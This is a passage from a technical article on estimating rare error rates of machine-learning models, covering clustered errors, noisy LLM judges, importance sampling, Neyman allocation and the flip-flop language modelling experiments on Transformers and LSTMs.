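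Per-sequence error rates from different test sets are not comparable. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 0.0001 per read, 1.1% of dense sequences would contain an error, but only 0.035% of sparse ones. For a claim about a training method, all tests of one trained model form a single cluster, because another run of the same training may produce a better or worse model.

### Clustered standard errors and resampling

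When a test does produce errors, the tester can estimate the clustering from the data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. Each prediction gets a score of 1 or 0, and the tester subtracts the overall mean from every score. Adding up these differences within each sequence c gives a total D_c, and the standard error for n predictions is

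SE = √(Σ D_c²) / n

If errors are independent, this is close to the ordinary standard error. If they cluster, a few sequences have large totals, and squaring gives those totals more weight. Suppose a model makes 12 errors on the dense set. If they fall in 12 different sequences, the standard error is 29% of the estimated rate. If they fall in two sequences, six in each, it is 71%, the same as for two independent errors.

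Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, which has 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages. The square of the ratio is the design effect, so the 9,622 DROP questions were equivalent to about 1,030 independent ones, and the 2,500 MGSM questions to about 700. For MGSM this implies a ρ of 0.28. Correlations between common errors may not carry over to rare ones, but by this standard, assuming a ρ of 0.05 is not extreme.

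The bootstrap can also handle clusters if the tester resamples whole sequences. The tester draws 3,000 sequences at random, with replacement, from the 3,000 in the test, keeps all the reads in each, calculates the error rate, and repeats this several thousand times. Drawing individual reads would break up the clusters and make the errors look independent.

After a test with no errors, both methods give an interval of zero width, just as the ordinary error bars do. Such a test can't be used to estimate ρ either, so the tester has to get ρ from another source, such as a harder distribution on which the model does fail, or use the per-sequence bound. Resampling is still unreliable when one sequence has failed. About 37% of the resamples leave that sequence out, and the 95th percentile of the error rate across all resamples is 3/3,000, below the exact upper bound of 4.74/3,000.

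### Asking the same question many times

Language models usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Testers often collect several answers to each prompt. These answers form a cluster too. For n prompts with K answers each, Miller gives the variance of the average score as

[Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n

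Here x is the model's average score on a prompt over many answers, and σ² is the variance of single answers to that prompt. Collecting more answers per prompt reduces E(σ²)/K but does not change Var(x), the variation between prompts. In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. Going from one answer per prompt to two then reduces the total variance by a third, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

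When errors are rare, collecting extra answers to each prompt can add nothing to the chance of finding one. Suppose a tester collects 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the model's overall error rate is 0.0001. If every prompt has that same error rate, the chance of seeing no errors in the 100,000 answers is about 1 in 22,000. If instead the model always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others, the chance of seeing no errors is 90%, the same as with one answer per prompt.

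Repeated sampling is the right way to measure the error rate on one particular prompt, for example one that many users send. Three thousand correct answers put that rate below 0.001, but they are almost no evidence about other prompts. To estimate an average over prompts, Miller advises averaging the scores of the answers to each prompt and calculating the standard error from those averages. *evalci* (2026), a software library for this kind of analysis, attributes Miller's threefold increase in the standard error to repeated sampling, but that figure comes from DROP, where different questions share a passage.

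Miller also warns against reducing the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. At temperature zero the model always chooses its most probable next word. If the answer is a single word, a prompt with a 1% chance of a wrong answer will then never fail, and one with a 60% chance will always fail. The test no longer measures the error rate of a system that samples its answers. When the model's probabilities for a single-word answer are available, the tester can use them directly instead of sampling.

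### When the marking is wrong

Most tasks have no exact answer key, and the person or program that marks the answers makes mistakes. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the probability that the marker fails a wrong answer, and *specificity* (Sp) is the probability that it passes a correct one. If the true error rate is p, the share of answers that the marker fails is, on average,

observed rate = p × Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)

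As p approaches zero, the observed rate approaches 1-Sp, the false alarm rate. Consider a marker that catches every error but wrongly fails 0.1% of correct answers:

| True error rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00100 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00101 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00110 |
| 0.001 | 0.00200 |
| 0.01 | 0.01099 |

If a developer cut the true error rate tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.00001, the observed rate would fall by only 8%. At a true rate of 0.0001, ten of every eleven answers that the marker fails are correct. Even a tester who knew the exact false alarm rate would need about 800,000 answers to have an 80% chance of showing that the observed rate is higher.

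A wrong entry in an answer key has a similar effect, except that it fails the same correct answer every time, so repeating the test doesn't average it out. One wrong entry per thousand questions is enough to hide a true error rate of 0.0001. (Vendrow and colleagues relabelled existing benchmarks to remove such entries.)

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Developers now often use a language model as the judge, because people are too slow and expensive to mark hundreds of thousands of answers. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, the tester can solve the equation for the true error rate:

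p = (observed rate + Sp - 1) / (Se + Sp - 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator of 1978, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect diagnostic test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language-model judges. They estimate Se and Sp from a calibration set, a sample of answers that have reliable labels and that the judge also marks.

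Rare errors require a very large calibration set. An error in the estimate of Sp shifts the estimate of p by almost the same amount, so measuring a rate of 0.0001 with a standard error of 10% of its value requires a standard error of 0.00001 or less for Sp. If the false alarm rate is 0.001, that takes 0.001/0.00001², or ten million, human-checked correct answers. Without the judge, people could measure the error rate to the same precision by marking one million answers. Whenever the judge's false alarm rate is above the true error rate, calibrating the judge this precisely takes more human labels than measuring the error rate without it.

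Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, study the simpler problem of showing that a failure rate is below a limit α. People mark a small set of outputs, and the judge marks the same set, which gives estimates of Se and of the false alarm rate F. On the judge's scale, the limit becomes α' = F + (Se-F)α. The judge then marks a much larger set of N outputs, and the model passes if the observed rate is far enough below α'. At 95% confidence, the required margin is 1.645 times the square root of

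α'(1-α')/N + α² Se(1-Se)/n₁ + (1-α)² F(1-F)/n₀

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of wrong and correct outputs in the human-marked set.

In Feng and colleagues' simulations, the limit is 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, and 25 of the 100 human-marked outputs are failures. The converted limit is 30%, but after subtracting the margin, the judge may mark at most 25% of the outputs as failures, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 18.8%. With the 100 human labels alone, the cut-off would be 17.9%, so the 10,000 judge labels raise it by less than one percentage point. If the judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate were known exactly, the cut-off would be 24.1%. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate them the "oracle gap". In this example, about 98% of the variance comes from the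 human-marked set, so adding more judge labels would hardly help.

They also derive the condition under which the judge improves on human labels alone. For failure rates near zero it is approximately

(Se-F)² > Se(1-Se)(α/p)² + F/p

A judge that catches every failure therefore needs a false alarm rate below the true failure rate, which agrees with the calculation above. A judge with no false alarms has to catch more than 80% of failures if the true rate is half the limit. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximations may be imprecise for rare failures and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds instead. But at a failure rate of 0.001, a random set of 100 human-marked outputs would contain no failures 90% of the time, and would then provide no information about sensitivity, whichever bounds are used.

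Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating Se and F separately. In its basic form, it takes the judge's failure rate on the large set and adds the average difference (human label minus judge label) on the small one. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, it usually had more statistical power than their method, but less than a test given the exact values of Se and F. It also depends on the human-marked set to reveal the judge's mistakes.

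Comparing models adds another risk, because the judge may be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that using one calibration for several models can bias the comparison, and that the bias grows as Se + Sp - 1 gets smaller. Suppose models A and B both have an error rate of 0.0001, but the judge wrongly fails 0.1% of A's correct answers and 0.12% of B's. Correcting B's rate with A's calibration gives 0.0003 if the judge catches every error and 0.0005 if it catches half of them.

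### Graders that miss errors

It is often less work to have people check only the answers that the judge fails. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a test of 60,000 answers produces about 60 false alarms, which a person can review. The review removes the false alarms but doesn't catch the errors that the judge misses. If it confirms no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/(n × Se), because each error reaches the reviewer with probability Se. A judge that misses half of the errors therefore doubles the number of tests needed for a bound of 0.0001, from 30,000 to 60,000.

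Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) planned their sample sizes this way in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They built scanners, which are language models that read the records of AI agents at work and look for flaws in the benchmark, such as a correct answer left where the agent can find it. They calculated how many records they would need to check, finding no flaw, to rule out a flaw in 5% or more of the records. The answer was about 75 with human graders, assumed to catch 80% of flawed records, and about 120 with scanners, assumed to catch 50%. The calculation treats the records as independent.

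Checking the assumed sensitivity takes far more work, because only records with a real flaw provide any information about it. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 verified cases, which would require people to read about 1,000 records if 10% had the flaw. At a rate of 0.0001 it would be a million. To find more cases, they deliberately reviewed a larger share of the records that the scanners had flagged and corrected for this with weights. They still fell short of 100 for every type of flaw:

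| Flaw | Verified cases | Sensitivity, GPT-5.4 scanner | Sensitivity, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can access the answer | 62 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Unclear answer format | 20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Answer is easy to guess | 19 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Broken tools | 10 | 0.74 | 0.17 |

The estimates are rough because there were so few cases (the 95% interval for the lowest is 0 to 0.46). Still, five of the eight are below the 50% that was meant to be a conservative assumption. At a sensitivity of 0.17, ruling out a 5% rate would take about 350 records instead of 120. The false alarm rates were between 3% and 16%, so the scanners could not have measured how often a rare flaw occurs without human review.

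Mohl and colleagues also planted flaws in some records to help develop the scanners, but left these out when measuring sensitivity. Planting errors can provide enough cases when real ones are rare, but sensitivity measured on planted errors applies to real ones only if the real ones are as easy for the judge to detect.

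## Dividing tests between typical inputs and the tails

A tester with a limited budget has to choose which inputs to test. An in-distribution test estimates the error rate users would see if their inputs followed the task distribution, but it seldom includes tail inputs. A test of tail inputs finds errors with fewer inputs, but the error rate it measures can be thousands of times higher than the overall rate. Because the two rates measure different things, combining them takes some arithmetic.

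Suppose the tester divides all possible inputs into groups that don't overlap. If group g has probability P_g under the task distribution and the model's error rate on it is e_g, then

overall error rate = Σ P_g e_g

Each term is one group's contribution to the overall error rate. The probabilities P_g don't depend on the model. For the flip-flop task, they follow from the definition of FFL(p), so only the error rates need testing. On most real tasks, the tester also has to estimate P_g, for instance from records of what users ask, and doubling the estimate for a tail doubles that tail's estimated contribution.

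### A worked example: long gaps

The gap is the number of instructions from the last write to the read. It is more than 100 if none of the 100 instructions before the read is a write. Under FFL(0.8), where 10% of instructions are writes, the chance of this is 0.9^100, or about 0.000027. Under FFL(0.98), where 1% are writes, it is 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

These figures are too high because they ignore the start of the sequence. The first instruction is always a write, so none of the first 101 instructions can be a read with such a long gap. About 62% of reads in FFL(0.8) and 72% in FFL(0.98) come after those 101 instructions, which lowers the two chances to 0.0000165 and 0.26.

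Now suppose that a model gets 1% of these long-gap reads wrong, independently of one another, and makes no other errors.

| | FFL(0.8) | FFL(0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reads with a gap above 100 | 0.0000165 | 0.26 |
| Error rate over all reads | 0.000000165 | 0.0026 |
| Reads needed for a 95% chance of seeing an error | 18 million | 1,140 |
| Sequences needed | 690,000 | 320 |

All sequences have the same length, so each takes about the same compute to run. The sparse test therefore finds the problem with about 1/2,100 of the compute.

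Suppose the tester runs all 100,000 sequences of the sparse set to estimate the overall error rate on FFL(0.8). About 93,000 of the reads have a gap above 100, and the model gets about 930 of them wrong. Dividing 930 by all 353,875 reads gives 0.26%, which is the error rate for FFL(0.98) and 16,000 times too high for FFL(0.8). To get the rate for FFL(0.8), the tester divides 930 by the 93,000 long-gap reads, which gives 1%, and multiplies by 0.0000165, the share of such reads in FFL(0.8). The result is 0.000000165, or one error in about six million reads. With 930 errors, the standard error is about 3% of the estimate. An in-distribution test would need 5.6 billion reads for the same precision.

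This gives only the contribution of long gaps, which equals the overall error rate here because the example assumes that the model never errs on other reads. A real tester would have to check that assumption. Even a perfect score on the in-distribution set leaves an upper bound of 0.00011 on the error rate, almost 700 times the contribution of the long gaps. Showing that the overall rate is below one in a million would take about 3.6 million typical reads without an error, however well the tester has measured the tail.

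### Importance weights

Importance sampling is a more general way to make the same correction. The tester draws inputs x₁, ..., x_n from a proposal distribution q, under which errors are more common than under the real distribution p. Each input gets an *importance weight*, its real probability divided by its probability under the proposal:

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

estimated error rate = (1/n) Σ w(x_i) × error(x_i)

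Here error(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average as long as q can produce every input on which the model errs. The long-gap calculation was a simple case with two weights. A long-gap read from the sparse set had a weight of 0.0000165/0.26, or about 0.00006, and every other read had one of about 1.4.

It might seem safer to weight whole sequences, since this needs no assumption about what causes the errors. With the number of wrong reads in place of error(x), the formula would then estimate the number of errors per sequence. In practice, it fails completely. The bits after writes and ignores are fair coin flips in both distributions and cancel out of the weight. Each ignore multiplies the weight by 0.8/0.98, and each free write or read multiplies it by 0.1/0.01, or 10. A typical FFL(0.98) sequence has 249 ignores and five other free instructions,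 so its weight is

(0.8/0.98)^249 × 10^5 ≈ 10^-17

Yet the weights must average 1 over the proposal distribution. Almost all of that average comes from sequences that look like typical FFL(0.8) sequences. These have weights of around 10^33, but FFL(0.98) almost never produces them. In a test of 100,000 sparse sequences, the largest weight would be about 10^-4 and the average weight would typically be 10^-8 or less. The estimated error rate would also be far too low.

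The error bar would not reveal the problem. All the weights in the sample are tiny, so their spread is tiny too, and the estimate looks precise. For this kind of reason, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, caution against judging accuracy by the sample variance. Checking whether the weights average close to 1 is more informative.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also derive how many samples the method needs. Under fairly general conditions the number is about e^D, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln w(x) over the real distribution. One of their examples compares two binomial distributions, which is exactly the case here, because the weight of a sequence depends only on how many of its 254 free instructions are ignores:

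D = 254 × [0.2 ln(10) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.98)] ≈ 254 × 0.298 ≈ 76

This gives about 10^33 sequences. The logarithm of the weight varies between sequences, so the figure could be off by a factor of about ten million in either direction, but even 10^26 sequences would be far too many to run. D grows in proportion to the length, so each additional instruction multiplies the number of sequences required by about 1.35. An input with ten free instructions would require only about 20 samples, so weighting can work well on short inputs.

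Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n takes essentially the same number of sequences. Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove a version for rare events, in which D compares the proposal with only the real inputs on which the event occurs. For errors at long gaps, this version lowers the requirement, but it is still above 10^25 sequences.

Older analyses use the variance of the weights instead. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) explains how this variance determines the effective sample size. For whole flip-flop sequences, the sample size calculated from the variance would be about 10^108. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) attributes such inflated figures to rare, very large weights, which dominate any average of squares. It also uses e^D as the threshold for rare events.

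### Grouping by gap length

The weights become manageable if they reflect only the feature that causes the errors. If the chance of an error depends on the gap alone, the weight of a read with gap d is the ratio of that gap's probabilities in the two distributions. Ignoring the start of the sequence, this is

(0.1 × 0.9^(d-1)) / (0.01 × 0.99^(d-1)) = 10 × (1/1.1)^(d-1)

The weight is 10 when the write comes just before the read, falls to 1 at a gap of about 25, and is about 0.0007 at a gap of 101. The squared weights average about 5.5, so for a quantity that varies equally at all gaps, the 353,875 sparse reads give an estimate about as precise as 64,000 in-distribution reads would. For errors at long gaps, it would take far more in-distribution reads to match their precision.

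A problem with this assumption is that the model also has access to the bit after an earlier read, which is another copy of the stored bit. Among the 100 instructions before a long-gap read, about 11 are earlier reads under FFL(0.8), but only about one is under FFL(0.98). For a model that copies from the latest read, the typical case would be easy and the sparse case hard.

Suppose a model errs only when the last 100 instructions contain neither a write nor a read. The chance of this is 0.98^100, or 13%, under FFL(0.98), but only 0.8^100, or two in ten billion, under FFL(0.8). If this model got 1% of the long-gap reads in the sparse set wrong, the conversion above would again give an overall rate of 0.000000165, about 47,000 times too high. The conversion could also give too low a rate if intervening reads confuse the model. A partial check is to compare error rates at the same gap in two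 distributions, such as FFL(0.9) and FFL(0.98). If the rates differ, the gap alone does not explain the errors.

On the flip-flop task, the tester can avoid making an assumption about the cause of errors by generating FFL(0.8) sequences that always contain a long gap. The tester chooses a position after the first 101 instructions for the scored read, with the final position ten times as likely as any other, and draws each of the 100 instructions before it as an ignore with probability 8/9 or a read with probability 1/9. All other instructions follow FFL(0.8). The scored reads then have exactly the same surroundings as long-gap reads in FFL(0.8). Finding an error that affects 1% of them takes 299 such sequences, slightly fewer than with FFL(0.98). The method requires a generator that the tester can control, which most natural tasks don't have.

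### How many tests each group should get

If the tester puts n_g independent tests into group g, the variance of the estimated overall rate is

Σ P_g² e_g(1-e_g) / n_g

For a fixed total number of tests, this is smallest when

n_g is proportional to P_g × √(e_g(1-e_g))

The statistician Jerzy Neyman published this rule in 1934, and it is now called *Neyman allocation*. The square root is the standard deviation of a single test result, so a group gets more tests if it is common or if its results vary a lot. For rare errors the square root is close to √e_g, so a group with 100 times the error rate of another gets ten times as many tests relative to its share of inputs.

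Suppose that users' reads come mostly from FFL(0.8), with 1% from dense sequences and 0.1% from sparse ones, and that the tester can run a million tests.

| Group | Share of reads | Error rate | Contribution to overall rate | Tests in proportion to share | Tests by Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 98.9% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 989,000 | 873,000 |
| Dense | 1% | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 10,000 | 88,000 |
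| Sparse | 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.00002 | 1,000 | 39,000 |

The overall error rate is 0.00004. Dividing the tests in proportion to the groups' shares gives a standard error of 16% of that rate. Dividing them equally gives 14%, and Neyman allocation gives 9%. Proportional division would need about three million tests to reach 9%. Under Neyman allocation, the typical group still gets most of the tests, although it accounts for only a quarter of the errors.

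Tests may also differ in the resources they use. If a test in group g uses c_g units of a resource, the best number of tests in that group is proportional to P_g × √(e_g(1-e_g)) / √c_g. Each sequence yields few sparse reads, so each sparse read requires more sequences. When c_g is measured in sequences, the sparse group's share of the reads in the example falls from 3.9% to 1.3%, and the dense group's rises from 8.8% to 17%.

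The rule requires the error rates, which the tester is trying to measure. A common solution is to estimate them with a small pilot test. This can fail badly when errors are rare, because a pilot that finds no errors in a group suggests that the group needs no further tests. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, simulated this with five groups whose error rates ranged from 2% to 35%. The group with the 2% rate made up half of the inputs, and a pilot of ten tests has an 82% chance of finding no errors in such a group. Two methods that treated early estimates as accurate had mean squared errors between 3.8 and 79 times that of the ideal allocation, depending on the method and the budget. Dividing the tests equally kept the mean squared error below 1.5 times the ideal.

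Their own method accounts for uncertainty in the early estimates. Before each test, it draws a plausible variance for every group from a posterior distribution and tests the group where one more result would help most if the drawn values were true. Groups with few results have a wide range of plausible variances, so they keep being tested. The mean squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal in the simulation and within about 8% on a real collection of online comments. But a 2% error rate is 200 times higher than one in 10,000, and the proof that the method approaches the ideal allocation assumes that no group has zero variance, which is false if the model never errs in some group. For very rare errors, a simpler precaution is to use each group's upper bound after the pilot instead of its observed rate.

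A smaller, cheaper model can also provide advance information. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked such a model each question ten times, grouped the questions by how much its answers varied, and gave more tests to the groups where it seemed less certain. Across four benchmarks, this method needed 15% to 28% fewer labelled answers than random sampling to reach the same precision. They also tried giving each question its own importance weight, but this did no better than random sampling. When the small model was confident about a question that was hard for the larger one, that question's weight became very large and could dominate the estimate.

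Like the flip-flop calculation, this supports using groups rather than individual weights. The savings were modest, though. On one benchmark, even an allocation based on the true variances cut the mean squared error by only about 17%, because errors were common and no group was extreme enough to make a large difference. Savings could be larger when errors are rare and concentrated in a few groups, but only if the smaller model is uncertain about the inputs where they occur.

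### The overall rate or the worst group

The overall error rate is the right target when all errors are about equally harmful and the task distribution matches actual use. Multiplying the rate by the number of reads then gives the expected number of errors. In the long-gap example, a system that performs ten million FFL(0.8) reads a day would make one or two errors a day, and an operator could decide whether that is acceptable.

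If the mix of inputs may change, the highest error rate in any group is a better target than the overall rate. The overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates, so a limit that holds for every group also holds for every mix of those groups. A limit on the overall rate may not hold for a different mix. For example, the same long-gap model has an error rate 16,000 times as high on FFL(0.98) as on FFL(0.8). The worst group also matters when an attacker can choose the inputs, or when a group consists of people who would bear all of its errors.

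Neyman allocation can serve this second purpose poorly. In the three-group example, a fourth group with one in a million of the reads and an error rate of 0.1% would get about nine of the million tests. Even if its error rate were actually 10%, those nine tests would find no errors 39% of the time. Morikawa and colleagues acknowledge that allocating tests to estimate a single average can leave small groups with few tests even when they matter for fairness or safety. They recommend choosing the groups that matter in advance and setting a minimum number of tests for each. A minimum of 30,000 would allow an upper bound of 0.0001 on the error rate of any group in which the tests found no errors, and the tester could divide the rest of the budget by Neyman's rule.

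A tester can claim that all groups are below a limit without using a stricter confidence level for each one. If any group is above the limit, that group has less than a 5% chance of passing, whatever happens in the others. But good models fail more often when they must pass several tests. A model whose true rate is half the limit in every group would pass three tests that allow no errors only about 1% of the time.

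The highest observed rate is also a biased estimate of the worst group's true rate. Suppose a model has an error rate of 0.0001 in each of 20 groups, and each group gets 10,000 tests. The expected number of errors is one per group, but there is about an 81% chance that at least one group will have three or more. A tester should test that group again on new inputs before concluding that it is worse than the others.

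Liu and colleagues, who introduced the flip-flop task, go further and demand zero errors everywhere. They call this an L∞ objective, after the notation for the largest of a set of values. They demand it because errors risk compounding and because they aim to eliminate such errors completely. They also suspect that language models contain internal parts that work like flip-flops. This strengthens the case for a worst-group target, because nobody chooses the sequences that such a part receives, so nobody knows what values of P_g to use.

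However, testing can show only that a model fails a standard of zero errors, not that it meets it. The free instructions in a flip-flop sequence can be chosen in 3^254, or more than 10^121, ways, so an exhaustive test is impossible, and a test that finds no errors gives only an upper bound on the error rate. A model that errs once in a million reads also fails the standard, just as one that errs once in a hundred does. Zero errors is still a reasonable standard for the flip-flop task, because an exact solution exists and the answer key is perfect. For other tasks, the tester could set a limit based on how the system will use the operation. If a task reads from memory 10,000 times and should succeed 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the limit is about one error in a million reads in every group that the task might involve.

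### Tails that the designer did not think of

A tail set covers only the tails its designer thought of, and any formula that combines groups has the same limitation. A designer can miss a tail even in a task as simple as the flip-flop task. Long gaps are the obvious danger, because a model that uses only the most recent symbols has to guess when the last write is further back. A designer who considered only long gaps would have built only the sparse set and missed the errors on dense sequences, where the last write is on average about two instructions away. Liu and colleagues point out that a reliance on recent symbols cannot explain these errors. They also checked one model's wrong answers in the two tails and found that the errors were not all at similar distances from the last write or read.

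Unusually long sequences are another possible tail. In a simpler version of the task, Liu and colleagues trained a small one-layer Transformer on sequences of length 500 and tested it on one of length 834, with the last write 800 steps before the end. Early in the sequence, the model's attention (the mechanism that selects which earlier positions to use) went to the correct write. Towards the end, it drifted to recent positions with no information about the stored bit. All three test sets in the main experiments use sequences of 512 symbols, so they cannot reveal failures that appear only at greater lengths.

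Some tail inputs are equally rare at every value of p. The ignored bits are fair coin flips in every FFL distribution, so the chance that 50 ignored bits in a row are all the opposite of the stored bit is 2^-50, or about one in 10^15. A model swayed by the majority of recent bits might fail on those sequences, but neither the sparse nor the dense set is likely to contain one. Both sets are also unlikely to contain a long run of writes followed by a long run of ignores, because each FFL distribution uses the same probabilities throughout a sequence.

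An in-distribution test gives some protection against unknown tails because it samples them in their real proportions. After a perfect score, the bound of 0.00011 also covers what all the unknown tails together add to the overall error rate, but the error rate within any one of them could still be 100%. To find such a tail, the tester has to look beyond the groups chosen in advance, for example with an algorithm that learns a proposal distribution from the errors it has already found.

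## What the flip-flop experiments found

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 Transformers on the flip-flop task. By the end of training, nearly all scored perfectly on the in-distribution test. The few exceptions were very shallow or badly tuned models that had not finished learning the task. The in-distribution test therefore gave almost no basis for choosing between them, although the models' error rates on the sparse and dense tails differed by orders of magnitude.

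The experiments date from 2023 and the models are tiny by current standards, so the results on architectures are partly out of date. But the gap between the in-distribution scores and the tail scores is still the clearest demonstration of the problem.

### The training runs

The baseline was a Transformer with six layers, eight attention heads per layer and 19 million weights. It trained for 10,000 steps, each on 16 new FFL(0.8) sequences. The total of 160,000 sequences is a small part of the released training set. A run took about ten minutes on one graphics processor. Because results varied widely between runs, Liu and colleagues repeated the baseline 500 times with different random seeds and ran at least 25 copies of each alternative whose effect they wanted to measure.

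The 160,000 training sequences contain about 4.2 million reads. By the calculation in the long-gap example, only about 70 have more than 100 instructions between the last write and the read, so the model can reach a perfect in-distribution score with almost no training on remembering the bit for that long. Dense sequences are just as unfamiliar, since a typical training sequence has about 26 writes and a dense one has about 115.

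The baseline made errors on both tails. It still answered correctly most of the time on the sparse tail, so it had learned to handle long gaps, but not reliably. Liu and colleagues found similar failures when they trained models to predict every symbol instead of only the bits after reads, and also when the stored value could be more than one bit.

### The LSTM comparison

The clearest contrast was with a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a design from 1997. An LSTM reads one symbol at a time and carries forward a fixed-size set of numbers as its memory, whereas a Transformer looks back over all the earlier symbols for each prediction. Liu and colleagues trained a one-layer LSTM with 133,000 weights 100 times, each time for 500 steps on 8,000 sequences, and none of the 100 models made an error on either tail.

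An LSTM training run would have included only three or four reads with a gap above 100. The LSTM still learned a rule that worked on long gaps, with much less data than the Transformers had, so a shortage of examples can't fully explain the Transformers' errors.

Each LSTM made no errors, so the upper bounds on its error rates are the same as for any other model with a perfect score on these test sets. The 100 runs also provide evidence about the training method. If 3% or more of such runs produced a model that made any error on these test sets, the chance of getting 100 perfect models in a row would be less than 5%.

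The 100 models answered about 70 million tail reads without an error. If all the reads were independent, this would put the models' average error rate below one in 23 million, but every model was tested on the same 103,000 sequences. If some rare kind of sequence makes every LSTM fail and is missing from the test sets, testing 100 models will miss it just as testing one would. Liu and colleagues caution that recurrent networks may fail at extremely long gaps.

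### Training on the tails

For Transformers, the most effective remedy was to include the tails in the training data. Liu and colleagues trained the baseline on an equal mixture of FFL(0.98), FFL(0.1) and a third distribution, which is FFL(0.9) in the main text and FFL(0.8) in the appendix. The difference probably matters little for the tails, since a third of the sequences are sparse and a third are dense either way. But it affects what the standard in-distribution test measures, because that test uses FFL(0.8), and a model trained on the mixture with FFL(0.9) would never have trained on that distribution.

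The mixture gives the model far more long gaps to train on. If these runs also used 160,000 sequences, about 53,000 of them were sparse and contained about 49,000 reads with a gap above 100, compared with 70 in the standard training data. Ten times as much FFL(0.8) data would contain only 700 such reads.

Error rates fell on all three distributions, and the tests found no errors in 6 of the 25 runs. Those six models may still be flawed. If all 25 models had an error rate of two in a million, and errors were independent, each would make 1.4 errors on average over the test sets, and about six would make none by luck. The result is compatible with a few flawless models among flawed ones, and also with 25 slightly flawed models. Testing the six on new sequences would help to tell these apart, because a model with an error rate of two in a million would make about ten errors in five million more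 reads.

Six of the 25 runs had a perfect score, which gives a two-sided 95% interval of about 9% to 45% for the proportion of perfect runs. A developer who trained one model with this recipe would more likely than not get a model with detectable errors.

Training on the mixture also puts FFL(0.98) and FFL(0.1) in the training distribution, so a perfect score on them provides little evidence about other unusual sequences. A tester would need new tails, such as longer sequences.

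### More data, larger models and regularization

Liu and colleagues also tried more common ways to improve a model. They trained for 3 and 10 times as many steps, either on new FFL(0.8) sequences or by repeating the same ones. Both methods reduced errors on the sparse tail but increased them on the dense tail. The gains were orders of magnitude smaller than those from the mixture. Changing the number of layers, the width of the model or the number of attention heads had no consistent effect.

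A tester with only the sparse set would have concluded that longer training makes the model more reliable. A tester with only the dense set would have concluded that it makes the model less reliable, and to one with only the in-distribution set, it would have seemed to make no difference.

Regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training data in fragile ways, had larger effects. Of the standard methods, dropout applied to the input helped most on the sparse tail, cutting errors by about a factor of 100. It randomly sets half of the numbers that represent each symbol to zero during training. "Attention sharpening", which penalizes the model for spreading its attention over many positions, was also among the best methods on the sparse tail. On the dense tail, the most helpful change was marking positions with a fixed formula instead of a learned one, but this had no clear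 benefit on the sparse tail. Changing the settings of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, made no significant difference on either tail.

No combination of settings reliably removed the errors. Liu and colleagues found it extremely difficult to consistently reduce errors in both tails at once. Their best models came from a joint search over dropout, position marking and attention sharpening, and even these still made errors.

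When a search this large tests every model on the same sequences, some models can score perfectly by chance. Suppose all 10,625 models had an error rate of one in 100,000 on both tails. Each would make about seven errors on average, but about ten models would make none. If a search turns up one model with a perfect score, the score is weak evidence until the model repeats it on new sequences. The LSTM result avoids this problem because it covers all 100 runs, not just the best.

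### A side test on pretrained language models

Liu and colleagues translated the task into English to check whether ordinary language models have the same weakness. "Alice turns the light on" and "Alice turns the light off" replaced writes, and sentences about Bob eating a banana or an apple replaced ignores. Each model received one short worked sequence and then had to complete "The light is turned". The models were three sizes of GPT-2, a 12-billion-weight Pythia model and the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX, all now several generations old.

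Larger models did better, and all of them did worse on longer sequences. Liu and colleagues conclude that models with around ten billion weights can do the task but make rare errors.

The test was too small to measure rare errors, though. Each point on their graph comes from 500 sequences with one answer each. A perfect score on 500 sequences gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the error rate, and a model that fails on one sequence in 500 would get a perfect score 37% of the time. Showing that the error rate doubles from 1% to 2% between two lengths would take about 2,300 sequences at each length. The test can therefore detect a large decline but gives little information about error rates below 1%, where nearly all the interesting differences between the small trained models lie.

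The test is also harder to interpret. Nobody knows how often sentences like these occur in the models' training data, so there is no clear division between typical and tail inputs. A model may also fail because it misunderstood the prompt. The researchers acknowledge both problems and describe the test as a quick corroboration.

### Why attention might fail on each tail

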